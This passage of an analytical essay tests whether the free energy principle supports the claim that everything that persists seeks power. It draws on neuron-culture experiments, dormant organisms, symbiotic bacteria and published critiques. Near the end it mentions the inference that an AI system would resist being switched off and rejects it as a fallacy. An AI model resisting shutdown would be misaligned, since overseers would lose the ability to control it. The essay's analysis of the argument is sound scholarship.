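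They compared 239 sessions of 20 minutes, played by 20 cultures, with 160 control sessions. In the controls, the paddle responded to a chip with no cells, to cells that received no information about the ball, or to random noise in a computer. Only the cultures that received the information and feedback hit more balls per rally in the last 15 minutes than in the first five. The human cultures did worse than the empty chips at first, but by the end both kinds of culture did better than every control.

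The improvement gave a t value of 6.15 for the mouse cultures and 10.44 for the human ones. Dividing by the square root of the number of sessions gives standardised gains of about 0.6 and 0.9, which psychologists usually call medium and large. This treats sessions from the same culture as independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks. The cultures also played poorly in absolute terms. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, counted an average of 69 rallies per session. Nearly every rally ends in a miss, so the cultures missed about once every 17 seconds, including the eight-second interruption after each miss.

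A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback:

| Condition | What followed a miss | Hits per rally during the session |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Random pulses, then a restart in a random direction | Rose significantly |
| Silent | No pulses for the same period, then a restart in a random direction | No significant rise |
| No feedback | The ball bounced off the back wall and play went on | No significant rise |

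In the last 15 minutes, the silent group still did better than the group with no feedback. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the random restart itself added a little unpredictability. Without feedback, the ball's initial direction determined its whole path, so the cells gained nothing by hitting it.

Measurements inside the cultures fit this account less well. Kagan and colleagues used the entropy of the cells' firing as a stand-in for average surprise. Entropy rose after the random pulses, as they had predicted, but it was even higher after silence, although the cells learned less from silence. They call the results supportive but "not conclusive".

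### Shaped by feedback

The two kinds of feedback differed in more than predictability. The random pulses had twice the voltage of the regular ones, came at a much lower rate and went on for 40 times as long. Kagan and colleagues point out that rapid, regular stimulation may stabilise the connections that have just been active, while random stimulation may break them up. If so, firing patterns that lead to hits would be preserved and those that lead to misses disrupted, and the culture would get better at Pong without representing a ball or expecting anything.

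The published criticism was mostly about wording. Thirty researchers signed Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023), *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, which challenged the claim that a single layer of neurons had shown "intelligent and sentient behavior". In their reply, *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) say they had meant "sentience" in a modest technical sense, defined in the original paper as being "responsive to sensory impressions". They accept that their introduction left out relevant earlier work, and propose that future papers include glossaries. An expert comment published by the Science Media Centre (2022) had already described the cultures' behaviour as "simple" circuit responses. These criticisms bear on whether "seeking" is the right word for what the cultures did, but don't cast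 doubt on the finding that they improved.

Later experiments confirm that neuron cultures can learn quickly, and that getting them to learn takes some effort. Khajehnejad and colleagues gave three standard learning algorithms 70 rallies each, about as many as a culture plays in a session, and the cultures improved more. The algorithms overtook them only after far more training. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) had cultures steer a simulated creature towards food by its smell. They screened 1,296 combinations of stimulation settings, retested the best 64 and found 12 that consistently produced learning. The low yield may only mean that it is hard to get a signal into living tissue. But if neurons took control of any unpredictable environment by default, finding settings that work should take less searching.

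Zhou and colleagues define reinforcing feedback as feedback that encourages outcomes the designer favours, which seems to describe DishBrain too. If Kagan and colleagues' hypothesis is right, swapping the two kinds of stimulation would have taught the cultures to avoid the ball. The cells could influence the game only through the paddle, and they learned to use it somewhat better. They could not acquire a second means of influence, or choose between a game with many options and an equally predictable game with few. An experiment on control-seeking would need to offer such a choice.

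The cells weren't acting to persist either. An incubator kept them warm and technicians replaced half of their nutrient fluid every two days, regardless of how well the cells played. Learning also didn't reliably carry over from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to start afresh each session.

### Learning with no way to act

In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) removed action from the experiment. They stimulated cultures of rat neurons through 32 electrodes, using pulses that depended on two hidden sources, each randomly on or off. Half of the electrodes copied source 1 with probability 0.75 and source 2 otherwise, and the other half did the reverse. Separating the sources is like telling two speakers apart using microphones that each pick up both.

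Over 100 sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to source 1 and others mainly to source 2. Drugs that made the cells more or less excitable disrupted this specialization. A computer model of the network failed in the same way when it started with a prior probability of 0.8 or 0.2 that a source was on, instead of the correct 0.5.

Isomura and colleagues then tried to predict the learning. They fitted a simple network model to a culture's responses and worked out which quantity the model's activity minimises. Earlier work had shown that this quantity equals variational free energy under a particular generative model. The resulting learning rule changes the connections in the direction that reduces this quantity fastest. Using data from the first ten sessions, the rule predicted the strengths of the connections through to session 100 with an error of less than 4%, and it predicted more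 than 80% of the responses in the final session.

This prediction is impressive and much more specific than anything that follows from the free energy principle alone, but it is about one network model. The learning rule strengthens connections between cells that are active together and adds a correction to keep activity in bounds, so a neuroscientist could have used it without knowing about free energy and got the same numbers.

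*Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (2025) reports a similar decline in free energy across 27 experiments. In the 2023 study, the researchers fixed the sequence of pulses in advance, so the cells could not affect which pulses came next, and their empowerment over the stimulation was zero throughout. The cultures reduced free energy entirely by changing themselves, as the listener did when she revised her belief about the cat.

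### Organisms that remake their surroundings

Outside the laboratory, organisms have to keep themselves alive, and many do so by altering their surroundings, which biologists call niche construction. In *Niche Construction*, Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman (2003) argue that this neglected process is part of evolution because it changes the conditions under which natural selection acts on the organisms' descendants. One of their examples is the earthworm, which still has kidneys suited to fresh water but lives on land, where it makes the soil wetter by burrowing and mixing it.

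*A vast 4,000-year-old spatial pattern of termite mounds* (Martin et al., 2018) describes about 200 million mounds in north-eastern Brazil, each roughly 2.5 metres high. Termites moved more than ten cubic kilometres of earth to build them.

*A variational approach to niche construction* (Constant and colleagues, 2018) extends the active inference account of action across generations. An organism that changes its surroundings to fit its expectations leaves its offspring an environment that already fits those expectations.

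*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* simulates a forager that learns the way to a target while its footsteps wear paths into the ground. The outcome depends on how readily the forager and the ground each change. Soft ground comes to fit a forager that is slow to change, whereas on hard ground the forager learns the terrain. Free energy falls in both cases, so the account doesn't favour control in particular.

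Organisms can also change their surroundings greatly without seeking control over what they change. The Brazilian mounds are heaps of soil from tunnels that termites dig to reach fallen leaves, not nests, and no termite gains anything from the pattern visible from the air. Similarly, the microbes that first filled the atmosphere with oxygen, more than two billion years ago, changed the planet more than any animal has, but the oxygen was a waste product. Unlike the astronomer who predicts an eclipse, the termites do affect the outcome, but they don't dig in order to make mounds. The tunnels are better evidence that termites seek control.

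### Organisms that last by doing less

Other organisms have survived for a very long time by becoming largely inactive. Sallon and colleagues (2008) grew a palm from a seed about 2,000 years old (*Germination, Genetics, and Growth of an Ancient Date Seed*). Shmakova and colleagues (2021) thawed a microscopic animal that then reproduced (*A living bdelloid rotifer from 24,000-year-old Arctic permafrost*). Morono and colleagues (2020) fed microbes from beneath the South Pacific seabed, and within 68 days many had taken up the food and divided (*Aerobic microbial life persists in oxic marine sediment as old as 101.5 million years*).

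The last figure is the age of the sediment, and the cells could be younger if their ancestors occasionally divided in the mud. Other famous claims are weaker. Cano and Borucki reported in 1995 that they had revived bacterial spores from amber 25 to 40 million years old, but other researchers have suspected modern contamination ever since. A seed that lasts 2,000 years in a dry ruin is enough to support the argument about control, even without the amber result.

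A dormant spore or seed has a tough coat, very little water and almost no chemical activity. It fits the idea of a steady state fairly well, and better than the constantly rebuilding organisms Nave has in mind. It persists the way the boulder does, except that its ancestors' history explains why it has a coat.

Some lineages have given up abilities for good. Bacteria that live inside insects are the extreme case, and genome sizes give a rough idea of how far they have gone:

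| Bacterium | Where it lives | Genome in base pairs | Predicted protein-coding genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Escherichia coli* K-12 | Descended from a gut strain, grows freely in the laboratory | 4,639,221 | 4,288 |
| *Buchnera* | Inside the cells of aphids | 640,681 | 583 |
| *Nasuia* | Inside the cells of leafhoppers | 112,091 | 137 |

The figures come from Blattner and colleagues (1997), Shigenobu and colleagues (2000), and Bennett and Moran (2013). *Buchnera* can live only inside aphids, which it supplies with amino acids they can't make. It lacks genes for defending itself and for building parts of its surface, as well as most of the regulatory genes that let free-living bacteria respond to changing conditions (Shigenobu et al., 2000). Yet aphids have been passing it to their offspring for an estimated 160 to 280 million years (Moran et al., 1993).

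Animals can also persist after losing genes and organs. Tapeworms have no gut and absorb food that their host has already digested. *The genomes of four tapeworm species reveal adaptations to parasitism* (Tsai et al., 2013) reports that tapeworms have lost 34 families of homeobox genes, which help to lay out the bodies of other animals.

*Buchnera* has a boundary of its own and has persisted for longer than most kinds of animal, so a claim about every persisting system has to cover it. That remains true even if one also treats the aphid and its bacteria as a single system in which the host does the controlling, which is a fair way to draw the boundary.

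A small genome isn't a reliable sign of weakness, though. The bacterium *Wolbachia* also lives inside insect cells, and the strain in fruit flies has a genome of about 1.27 million base pairs, little more than a quarter of *E. coli*'s. *Wolbachia* has lost many abilities, but it still strongly influences its host's reproduction. It alters the sperm of infected males so that they have few surviving offspring with uninfected females, which helps the infection spread. Dormant spores and *Buchnera* are better evidence than parasites as a group that organisms can persist with little control.

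The bacterium *Buchnera* and dormant seeds are both clear counterexamples to the claim that everything that persists tries to gain growing control over other things, or tries to keep many options open. *Buchnera* has been losing options for more than a hundred million years. It better fits the weaker claim that a living thing has enough influence to stay within viable bounds, since it still takes in nutrients and copies itself. Even this claim looks doubtful for a dormant seed, which stays within its bounds by being hard to damage.

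### Scrambling what a system knows

A seed in a ruin and a bird looking for food both persist, but only the bird seems to depend on knowing where things are. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency and non-equilibrium statistical physics*, make this difference measurable. They start with the mutual information between a system and its environment, which includes every correlation, useful or not, such as the one between a stone's temperature and the weather. They define semantic information as the part that is "causally necessary for the system to maintain its own existence".

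The method is to imagine a large number of copies of the system, each in its own surroundings, and to shuffle them. Every copy keeps its internal state but gets the surroundings of another copy. The mixture of internal states is the same as before, and so is the mixture of surroundings, but the correlation between them is gone. One then lets time run and compares how well the shuffled and unshuffled copies have held together. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure this by the negative entropy of the system's later states, which they call its viability:

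Value of information = viability with the correlation intact − viability after scrambling

Suppose food is equally likely to lie to the left or the right of a small forager, whose internal state points towards it. If it goes the right way it survives with probability 0.9, and if it goes the wrong way, 0.1. After scrambling, the pointer is right only half the time, so the chance of survival drops to 0.5. Count being alive as one state and, as in the earlier example of a dead agent's remains, being dead as 100 equally likely states. Compare the forager with a spore that has a 0.9 chance of surviving wherever it is:

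| System | Entropy with correlation intact | Entropy after scrambling | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forager | 0.786 | 2.996 | 2.210 |
| Spore | 0.786 | 0.786 | 0 |

Before scrambling, the two look equally durable. The value of the information is the viability the system would lose without it, whereas the amount of semantic information is how much of the correlation the system needs. If the forager's internal state also matched the colour of the food, it would carry 1.386 nats of information about its surroundings, but only the 0.693 nats about direction would be semantic, because scrambling the colour would not affect the forager's survival.

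Sowinski and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, measured a simulated forager's viability by its expected lifetime and scrambled its information by adding noise to its sensor. The noise had little effect on its lifetime up to a threshold, so the forager had been carrying more information than it needed. Beyond that threshold, it died much sooner.

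The same test distinguishes cellars from heated rooms, even though the two have identical steady-state densities. If we connect each thermostat to the temperature of some other house, the heated rooms soon drift too hot or too cold. The cellars, which have no thermostats, stay at 18 degrees. The test would also show whether the "belief" that the free energy principle attributes to a system's interior has any effect. For example, an animal's core temperature may carry information about the weather that the animal never uses.

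The answer depends on choices that Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave to the investigator, including where the system ends, which initial conditions to consider and how long to wait. The waiting time matters a great deal for spores. Kikuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Electrochemical potential enables dormant spores to integrate environmental signals*, gave *Bacillus subtilis* spores pulses of nutrients too brief to make them germinate. With each pulse the spores released some of their stored potassium, which brought them closer to germinating, so in effect they added up the evidence for food. Scrambling a spore's information may not affect its survival over a century in dry soil, but it could be fatal over a period that includes germination, because a spore that germinates where there is no food will probably starve.

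The choice of initial conditions also matters. Shuffling the imagined spores changes little if they are all in similar soil. But if half are heat-resistant spores in hot springs and half are ordinary spores in cool mud, shuffling puts many where they can't survive. In that case, a spore's coat carries information about its surroundings as a result of natural selection long before the spore existed.

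Needing information is also different from seeking control. A mussel on the shore closes its shell when the tide goes out. It might well dry out if its timing were scrambled, so its persistence depends on information about the tide, but it has no influence over the tide. A high value of information shows that a system does not persist as a boulder does, but not whether it uses the information to control its surroundings or to protect itself from them.

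### The organisms nobody can observe

Everything biologists study has survived long enough for them to study it, which makes the record misleading. Ancient spores are an example. If a spore has a 1% chance of dying each year, half of any batch will be dead in 69 years, but about 43,000 out of a billion will still be alive after 1,000 years. Someone who revives one of them may conclude that spores typically last a millennium, even though most died long before. The survivors are still a counterexample, because they persisted without control, but they are weak evidence about whether shutting down is a good way to last.

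The shrunken bacteria raise a similar doubt. In *Heritable symbiosis* (2015), Bennett and Moran compare this way of life to a rabbit hole. The bacteria keep losing genes, partly by accident, while the insect comes to depend on a partner that works less and less well. Some insects have replaced their old bacteria with new ones. Others may have died out along with theirs, and nobody can count those. *Buchnera* shows that a lineage can last for an extremely long time with very little control, but it could be one of the lucky ones.

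Survivorship bias matters just as much for organisms that do gain control. Today's beavers and termites descend from lineages that altered the landscape and survived, while lineages that exhausted their food or poisoned their own ponds left no descendants to observe. So even if most surviving species had considerable control over their surroundings, that wouldn't show that gaining control usually helps a system persist, let alone that persisting requires it.

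Natural selection also favors leaving descendants, which can conflict with staying alive. A Pacific salmon stops feeding when it heads upriver to spawn and dies soon after spawning. A salmon that stayed at sea might live longer but would leave no young. Much of the growth and gathering of resources in nature probably comes from competition to reproduce. Boulders don't take part in this competition, and the steady-state density of a single organism leaves it out.

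## If the principle cannot be false, does the inference fail?

A dormant seed is a counterexample to the claim that everything that persists seeks power, but nothing a seed does could falsify the free energy principle. Friston and colleagues accept that the principle, as mathematics, is not falsifiable. Some critics think this is reason enough to discard the principle and anything inferred from it.

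Critics usually combine four complaints: no observation could refute the principle, it is trivial, it explains nothing, and its supporters mistake a model for the thing modelled. One of these can be true without the others. No observation could refute Fermat's Last Theorem, but it took more than 350 years to prove, so it isn't trivial. A street map doesn't explain how a city grew, but people can use one without mistaking it for the city. The complaints also weaken different steps in the argument from persistence to power, and one of them doesn't weaken any step.

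### Beyond refutation

In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who writes about the brain and AI safety, calls the principle "an unfalsifiable tautology". He means that it is a tautology in the way every proved theorem is. Anything that follows from the principle also follows from the premises used to prove it, so he sees no need ever to think about the principle itself.

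In *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory*, Mangalam (2025) is much harsher, calling the principle "fundamentally unscientific" and objecting that every outcome ends up as evidence for it. In *Making life & mind as clear as possible, but not clearer*, Gomez-Marin applies to the principle a remark by the biologists Richard Levins and Richard Lewontin: "a theory that can explain everything explains nothing".

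One response is to accept that the principle is empty and deny that this is a fault. *The math is not the territory* (Andrews, 2021) distinguishes a model's mathematical structure from its construal, which is what someone takes the mathematics to be about. In 1910 Alfred Lotka published a pair of equations for chemical reactions. In 1926 Vito Volterra used equations of the same form to explain why predatory fish in the Adriatic had multiplied and their prey had dwindled during the First World War, when fishing almost stopped. Counting fish could show that the Adriatic doesn't follow these equations without refuting the mathematics. Andrews wants to reserve the name "free energy principle" for the bare structure and "bite the bullet on vacuousness". On this view, demanding predictions from the principle is a category mistake, and only the models that people build with it can be right or wrong.

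Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, agree, and compare trying to falsify the principle to trying to falsify calculus. Defenders also compare it to Hamilton's principle in mechanics, under which a ball moving between two points in a given time takes a path that makes a quantity called the action stationary, which often means as small as possible. Hamilton's principle alone doesn't determine how far a dropped ball falls in a second. Calculating that distance, which is 4.9 metres on Earth and 0.8 metres on the Moon, also requires a formula for the ball's energies.

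The comparison is fair, though slightly too generous to the free energy principle. The same few energy formulas work for many falling, swinging and orbiting bodies, so physicists seldom have to invent one. Anyone applying the free energy principle usually has to write a new generative model for each kind of system. Ramstead and colleagues acknowledge that this is often far from easy, and that the chosen model "does most of the heavy lifting".

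A premise that can't be false doesn't make an argument fail. If there are more pigeons than pigeonholes, at least two pigeons must share a hole, and no observation could show otherwise. London has several million inhabitants and nobody has as many as a million hairs on their head, so at least two Londoners must have the same number of hairs. This conclusion is about real people, and its factual content comes entirely from the population of London and the limit on hair, which someone could check.

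Unfalsifiability therefore doesn't break any link in the argument from persistence to power, but it does affect what counts as evidence. Experiments can't support link 1 if no result could count against it, so the neurons that improved at Pong did not confirm that whatever persists minimises surprisal. Mangalam's complaint is justified whenever a supporter cites an experiment as proof of the principle, then says the principle is only mathematics when another experiment gives an unfavourable result.

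### Trivial about what?

Ramstead and colleagues acknowledge that the principle reveals little about any particular system. They say their mathematics formalises a truism, that "on average, systems will do what it is that they do on average". They also grant that, on one reading, things model their surroundings only in a "very trivial sense". Even a stone on a riverbank models the air temperature in this sense.

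What the principle implies about conduct is trivial, although its derivation isn't. The derivation took several attempts to repair, and some things that persist still don't meet its conditions. Byrnes offers a quick way to show that the implications are trivial. He summarises the principle's premises as something like homeostasis and bodily integrity. When somebody claims that the principle implies that organisms do X, he suggests looking for a very simple imaginary system that has both properties and doesn't do X.

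A system can persist without trying to gain more control. Suppose a capsule sits in a tidal pool, with an intact wall and a single pore. It closes the pore when the water outside is too salty and opens it when the water is fresher. Its contents stay within bounds and its wall stays whole, possibly for centuries. Because the pore has only two settings, the capsule's empowerment over what it senses next can never exceed one bit. The capsule does nothing to get a second pore or to change the pool.

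A defender could add a condition that the capsule doesn't meet, such as that the system must plan, but then the premise would no longer cover everything that persists. So triviality, unlike unfalsifiability, blocks any direct step from link 1 to a conclusion about how all persisting systems behave. It has no bearing on systems if we know more about them than that they persist.

### Is the principle any help?

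Byrnes considers the free energy principle a curiosity, a theorem that never comes up unless somebody chooses to mention it. He has yet to find a claim about how the brain works that is easier to discuss with it than without it. His example of a useful theorem is Noether's, which connects each continuous symmetry in the laws of physics to a quantity that stays constant. A physicist could show that an isolated molecule keeps its angular momentum without mentioning Noether's theorem, but would more or less have to prove it along the way.

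Byrnes's test case is a thermostat. One can say it "predicts" a constant temperature and that the heater makes the prediction come true. He asks what would happen if the switch were sticky, or if a heater had two thermostats and ran only when both called for heat. Anyone who thinks of the thermostat as a feedback device can work out that a sticky switch makes the temperature swing more widely, and that the heater with two thermostats stays off until the warmer of the two spots is cold enough. Byrnes bets that people who start from predictions would find these questions hard. Mangalam makes the same complaint more bluntly, saying that active inference is ordinary feedback control under another name.

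In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, Roman Leventov (2023) answers that control theory works best for machines that engineers have designed part by part. Brains and trained neural networks grow or learn their structure, and nobody knows what form the most advanced AI systems will take, so he thinks a vocabulary that covers them all is useful. He also disputes another of Byrnes's examples, in which a lizard moves between warm and cool spots. Byrnes finds it natural to say that the lizard maximises a reward and perverse to say that it predicts its own temperature. Leventov replies that neither description is more normal than the other, and that researchers should find out which better predicts the lizard's behaviour. He adds that when observations are free of noise, active inference becomes equivalent to a standard form of reward maximisation, so both descriptions can be correct.

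This is a good reply, but it doesn't help the argument about power. If the two descriptions are equivalent, calling the lizard a surprise minimiser gives no new reason to expect it to take over the rock. Under either description, what it does to get more control will depend on how warm it wants to be and what stands in its way.

Leventov cites the neurons that played Pong as a case where active inference is useful. He thinks their learning would be hard to explain any other way, short of simulating every cell. But Kagan and colleagues themselves raised a simpler possibility, that the pulses act directly on the connections between cells. Still, Mangalam goes too far in saying that the principle has never produced a novel, testable prediction. Kagan's and Isomura's teams both made such predictions about their neuron cultures. The predictions came from particular models, as Andrews would expect,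 and they could have failed.

The most important part of the exchange is Leventov's concession that the free energy principle "in itself, is not a theory of agency". In the path version of the principle, a thing's internal states encode beliefs about what is happening outside it over the same period. An agent also needs beliefs about the future that serve as its goals, and active inference adds these. Leventov finds the usual transition from the principle to active inference unconvincing, and prefers to regard active inference as a theory that the principle inspired. He thinks the Pong experiment may be evidence that living neurons make the transition anyway.

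If he is right, link 2 is a separate hypothesis about certain systems, not a consequence of link 1, and it may be true of neurons but not of pebbles. The complaint about usefulness then doesn't refute any of the links, but it does make the first one unnecessary. Someone who wants to argue that long-range planners gather resources can start with the planners, without mentioning free energy.

### Contour lines and mountains

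In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers in this field have often mistaken features of their models for features of the systems they study, like someone who expects to find a map's contour lines on the hillside. They separate two uses of the Markov blanket and name each after a person.

A "Pearl blanket" is a feature of a model. Suppose a cat or a burglar can trigger a house's motion sensor, which sets off an alarm. A power surge can also set off the alarm, and the neighbours telephone if they hear it. To judge whether anything moved, someone needs to know about the cat, the burglar, the alarm and the surge. Once they know these, the telephone calls add nothing. Those four facts are the Markov blanket of "something moved". The surge is included because it would explain the alarm and so make movement less likely, even though it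 isn't part of any physical boundary around the movement.

A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary, such as the edge of an organism. Bruineberg and colleagues trace this use largely to a simulation in *Life as We Know It*, Friston's 2013 paper. Particles drifted in a fluid, pushed by short-range forces, until they formed a clump. Friston recorded which particles affected which others electrochemically, designated the eight most densely connected as the inside, and worked out their blanket. The blanket looks like a cell wall on the screen, but the record left out the mechanical forces between particles, and a different connection threshold would have moved the blanket. Because the forces were short-range, the blanket was also bound to lie close around whichever particles he picked.

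The knee-jerk reflex shows that a blanket can be a poor match for a body's physical boundary. A doctor's hammer or a command from the patient's brain can activate the nerve cells in the spine that make the leg kick. If the command is an internal state, then its blanket includes the nerve cells and also the hammer, which also activates them, for the same reason that the movement's blanket included the power surge. The patient's boundary then includes the doctor's hammer. A more detailed diagram could remove the hammer from the blanket, but then the boundary depends on how much detail somebody chose to draw.

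Minimising free energy doesn't distinguish the systems with real boundaries either. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that researchers have described the Earth's climate as minimising free energy, and even the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that regulates the speed of a steam engine. They conclude that supporters must either treat a blanket as part of a model, which is harmless but doesn't settle where organisms end, or supply a further argument that it exists in the world, which nobody has yet done.

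Several replies dispute how sharp this choice is. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, propose a continuum between the two uses. That seems sensible. A cell dies without its membrane, which makes the membrane a strong candidate for a real boundary, while the boundary of Belgium's economy depends much more on where an economist chooses to draw it. Robertson, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff, summarising their article *The Literalist Fallacy and the Free Energy Principle* (2025), defend realism about some of the models. They think a simplified model can be partly true, and that opponents are wrong to require realists to believe that organisms literally embody the equations. They count successful models of eye movements as initial evidence, but don't claim that every model deserves the same trust.

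Ramstead and colleagues deny any confusion. A scientist's model describes a thing together with its surroundings, and within that model the inside of the thing tracks the outside. The scientist has therefore mapped a part of the territory "that behaves as if it were a map". The scientist's model and the thing's model remain distinct. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) presents the same feature as an advantage, because free energy tracks how a model depends on the thing it models.

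They also argue that the principle yields the best possible model, given what the modeller knows. This argument relies on the principle's equivalence to the principle of maximum entropy, a rule for assigning probabilities without assuming more than one knows. If someone knows only that a die has six faces, the rule gives each face a probability of 1/6. If she also knows that its throws average 4.5 instead of 3.5, the rule gives a six a probability of 0.347 and a one only 0.054. The rule cannot supply that average. Similarly, the best model of a king may show him seizing provinces, but only because of what we already knew about kings.

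### What "as if" can support

In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston himself writes that the brain looks as if it were making sense of its sensations under a generative model, and that this "as if" expresses a mathematical equivalence. An astronomer can describe the Moon's motion exactly by treating it as a ball with a position and a velocity, but anyone who wants to land on it needs a finer description that includes craters. He argues that each description is exact at its own scale, so neither is an approximation of the other. Similarly, he thinks inference can be an exact description of the activity of populations of neurons.

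The "as if" wording protects the principle from the charge of confusing a model with the thing it models, as long as nobody drops the "as if". Gomez-Marin warns that scientists are constantly tempted to read it as "is". The argument from persistence to power makes this mistake at link 2, where it treats systems that move as if they were reducing surprisal as systems that plan to reduce it.

Friston's own example shows why the step fails. The Moon moves as if it were a smooth ball, and describing it that way works perfectly for predicting eclipses, but a pilot who inferred that it had no craters would crash. Whether something compares possible futures before it acts also depends on details that a description of its motion can leave out. The same description can be exact at one scale for two systems, even if only one of them contains anything that looks ahead. The cellar and the heated room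 were such a pair, with the same statistics but quite different internal workings.

The charge of mistaking the model for the territory is therefore the one that defeats link 2 as a general claim. Proving that some blankets are real boundaries doesn't rescue it. *The emperor has no blanket! (2022)* argues that Friston blankets, even if accepted, don't establish what supporters expect them to, and this is certainly true of power. A seed's coat is a real boundary, but having one doesn't mean that the seed seeks power.

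### Two claims in the same words

Supporters of the free energy principle have claimed that nothing can organise itself without minimising free energy, and that this reveals how the brain works. In *Is the brain an organ for free energy minimisation?*, Daniel Williams (2021) argues that they mean different things by "minimising free energy" in the two claims. The "Descriptive" principle redescribes the fact that self-organising systems exist. It plausibly holds for all of them but has no important implications for the brain. The "Explanatory" principle is about how such systems keep themselves in existence. It would have implications for the brain if it were true, but a system could exist without satisfying it.

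The fallacy is easy to commit with any sufficiently flexible description. An economist can describe whatever a shopper buys as maximising some utility function. People who deliberately maximise their utility compare prices. It doesn't follow that every shopper compares prices, because the economist's description fits the purchases however the shopper chose them.

Williams is concerned with theories of the brain, but the same ambiguity would carry an argument from persistence to power. It helps to divide his second reading in two, since an animal can regulate itself without planning:

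| What "minimises free energy" means | What it covers | What follows about control |
|---|---|---|
| An observer can describe the motion that way | A boulder, a mussel and a person, if each meets the conditions of the derivation | Nothing |
| Something inside the system works to keep it within bounds | The mussel and the person | It has some influence over its own condition |
| The system compares plans by their expected free energy | The person, perhaps, and some artificial agents | It may seek more control, depending on its preferences, its horizon and its circumstances |

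The conclusion that all persisting systems seek power requires a reading of the principle that covers all of them and also gives a reason to expect power-seeking. The weak reading covers everything but gives no such reason. The strong reading may give one, but it no longer covers everything.

No improvement in the mathematics could yield a property that every persisting system has and that is enough to make a system seek power. A boulder persists but doesn't seek power. So for any given property, including one that nobody has yet discovered, either the boulder lacks it or having it isn't enough.

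Jakob Hohwy, in *The Neural Organ Explains the Mind*, takes the strong reading and defends it for all organisms. He describes the principle as "hostage to empirical fortune" and compares its ambition to that of the theory of evolution. If biologists found conclusive evidence that evolution didn't explain why most spiders have eight eyes, people would begin to doubt its other explanations too. He argues that an explanation this fundamental holds everywhere or not at all, because it would be an extraordinary coincidence if organisms had two unrelated ways of keeping themselves in their expected states. He grants that the free energy principle has far less evidence than evolution.

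It isn't obvious that two ways of persisting would be such a coincidence. A seed lasts because its coat is tough and a bird lasts because it finds food, and natural selection accounts for both. Even if Hohwy is right, the comparison with evolution works against link 3. Natural selection applies to whales and to tapeworms, but biologists don't infer that every lineage will grow a bigger brain or keep its gut. A universal mechanism can push different organisms in opposite directions, because the result depends on where each one starts and what it needs. So limpets would still cling to rocks and usurpers would still plot even if every organism minimised free energy by an actual internal process.

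A weaker claim would be that, among things that last through great changes in their surroundings, those that control their surroundings are more common than chance would suggest. That could well be true, but the free energy principle provides no support for it. It is an empirical hypothesis, which biologists would have to test by comparing the lineages that survived with those that died out.

### Power that a boulder has

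One can save the universal conclusion by changing what it means. One could define a system's power as the probability that it will still be in its usual states a year from now, and say that it "seeks" power if its average drift is towards those states. Everything that persists then has power and seeks it. The argument holds for pebbles under these definitions, and nothing can refute it.

The score also ranks things oddly. A granite boulder might score 0.9999, while a president with an even chance of losing an election, and with it almost her whole way of life, might score 0.5. If she cancels the election and her enemies multiply, her score could fall further even as her control over the army, the courts and the newspapers grows.

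Gallow objected to definitions that automatically make power useful. The thin definition has a similar defect, because it makes power universal by removing what distinguishes power from mere persistence. "Every persisting system seeks power" then restates link 1 in more alarming words. The word "seeks" also means little here. Andrews remarks that, in the mathematics, a system prefers its typical states only in the way that a ball likes to roll downhill.

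This definition is harmless as long as nobody forgets it. A computer left unplugged in a cupboard has a lot of power in the thin sense, because it will stay in its usual states for a year. The danger is that someone might prove a conclusion about power in the thin sense and then draw one about power in the thick sense, for instance that an AI system will resist being switched off because everything that persists seeks power. That repeats the fallacy Williams describes, with "power" as the ambiguous term.

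### Systems that really do look ahead

The four complaints don't apply to a system that we have independent reason to think plans, but it is hard to identify such systems without relying on "as if". Byrnes contrasts a thermostat with a supercomputer that forecasts the weather. The supercomputer predicts in the ordinary sense, because it produces a signal now that its designers have tuned to match another signal that will arrive later, and the thermostat contains no such signal. Leventov complains that Byrnes never defines the difference between explicit and implicit prediction, but this description of forecasting comes close to a definition, and an engineer could check whether a machine fits it.

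A system can forecast without seeking control. The weather computer forecasts rain but has no preferences about it and cannot affect it. A system may seek control if it forecasts the results of its own possible actions, compares them with what it prefers, and can act to reduce the difference. Link 3 can hold for such a system, and claims about it can turn out false.

Suppose thieves might now steal wood from the woman in the cabin. Earlier she needed only a fixed amount, because none of it could go missing. She wants to be sure of staying warm on one particular night, and one pile of wood is enough. She can hide several piles in different places, and thieves find each one with probability 0.1, independently of the others. As before, being warm has a surprisal of 0.051 and being cold has a surprisal of 2.996. Each pile she hides adds 0.1 to her total surprisal, because her hands get cold.

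| Piles hidden | Average surprisal, thieves find 1 in 10 | Average surprisal, thieves find 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.996 | 2.996 |
| 1 | 0.346 | 1.524 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.787 |
| 3 | 0.054 | 0.419 |
| 4 | 0.052 | 0.235 |
| 5 | 0.051 | 0.143 |

In the safer valley, the second pile lowers her average surprisal by 0.265 and is worth the effort, but the third lowers it by only 0.027, so she stops at two. In the more dangerous valley she stops at four. If hiding wood took no effort, every further pile would lower her average surprisal slightly, and she would never have a reason to stop. The best case for link 3 is therefore a planner that faces a risk it can't remove and can add protection without effort. Such a planner wants more without limit, although each addition matters less than the one before.

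These predictions would fail if the woman hid one pile in both valleys, or gave up hiding wood when the thieves got bolder. This account of what she prefers, expects and minds doing would then be wrong, but somebody could still write down a generative model under which her behaviour minimises free energy.
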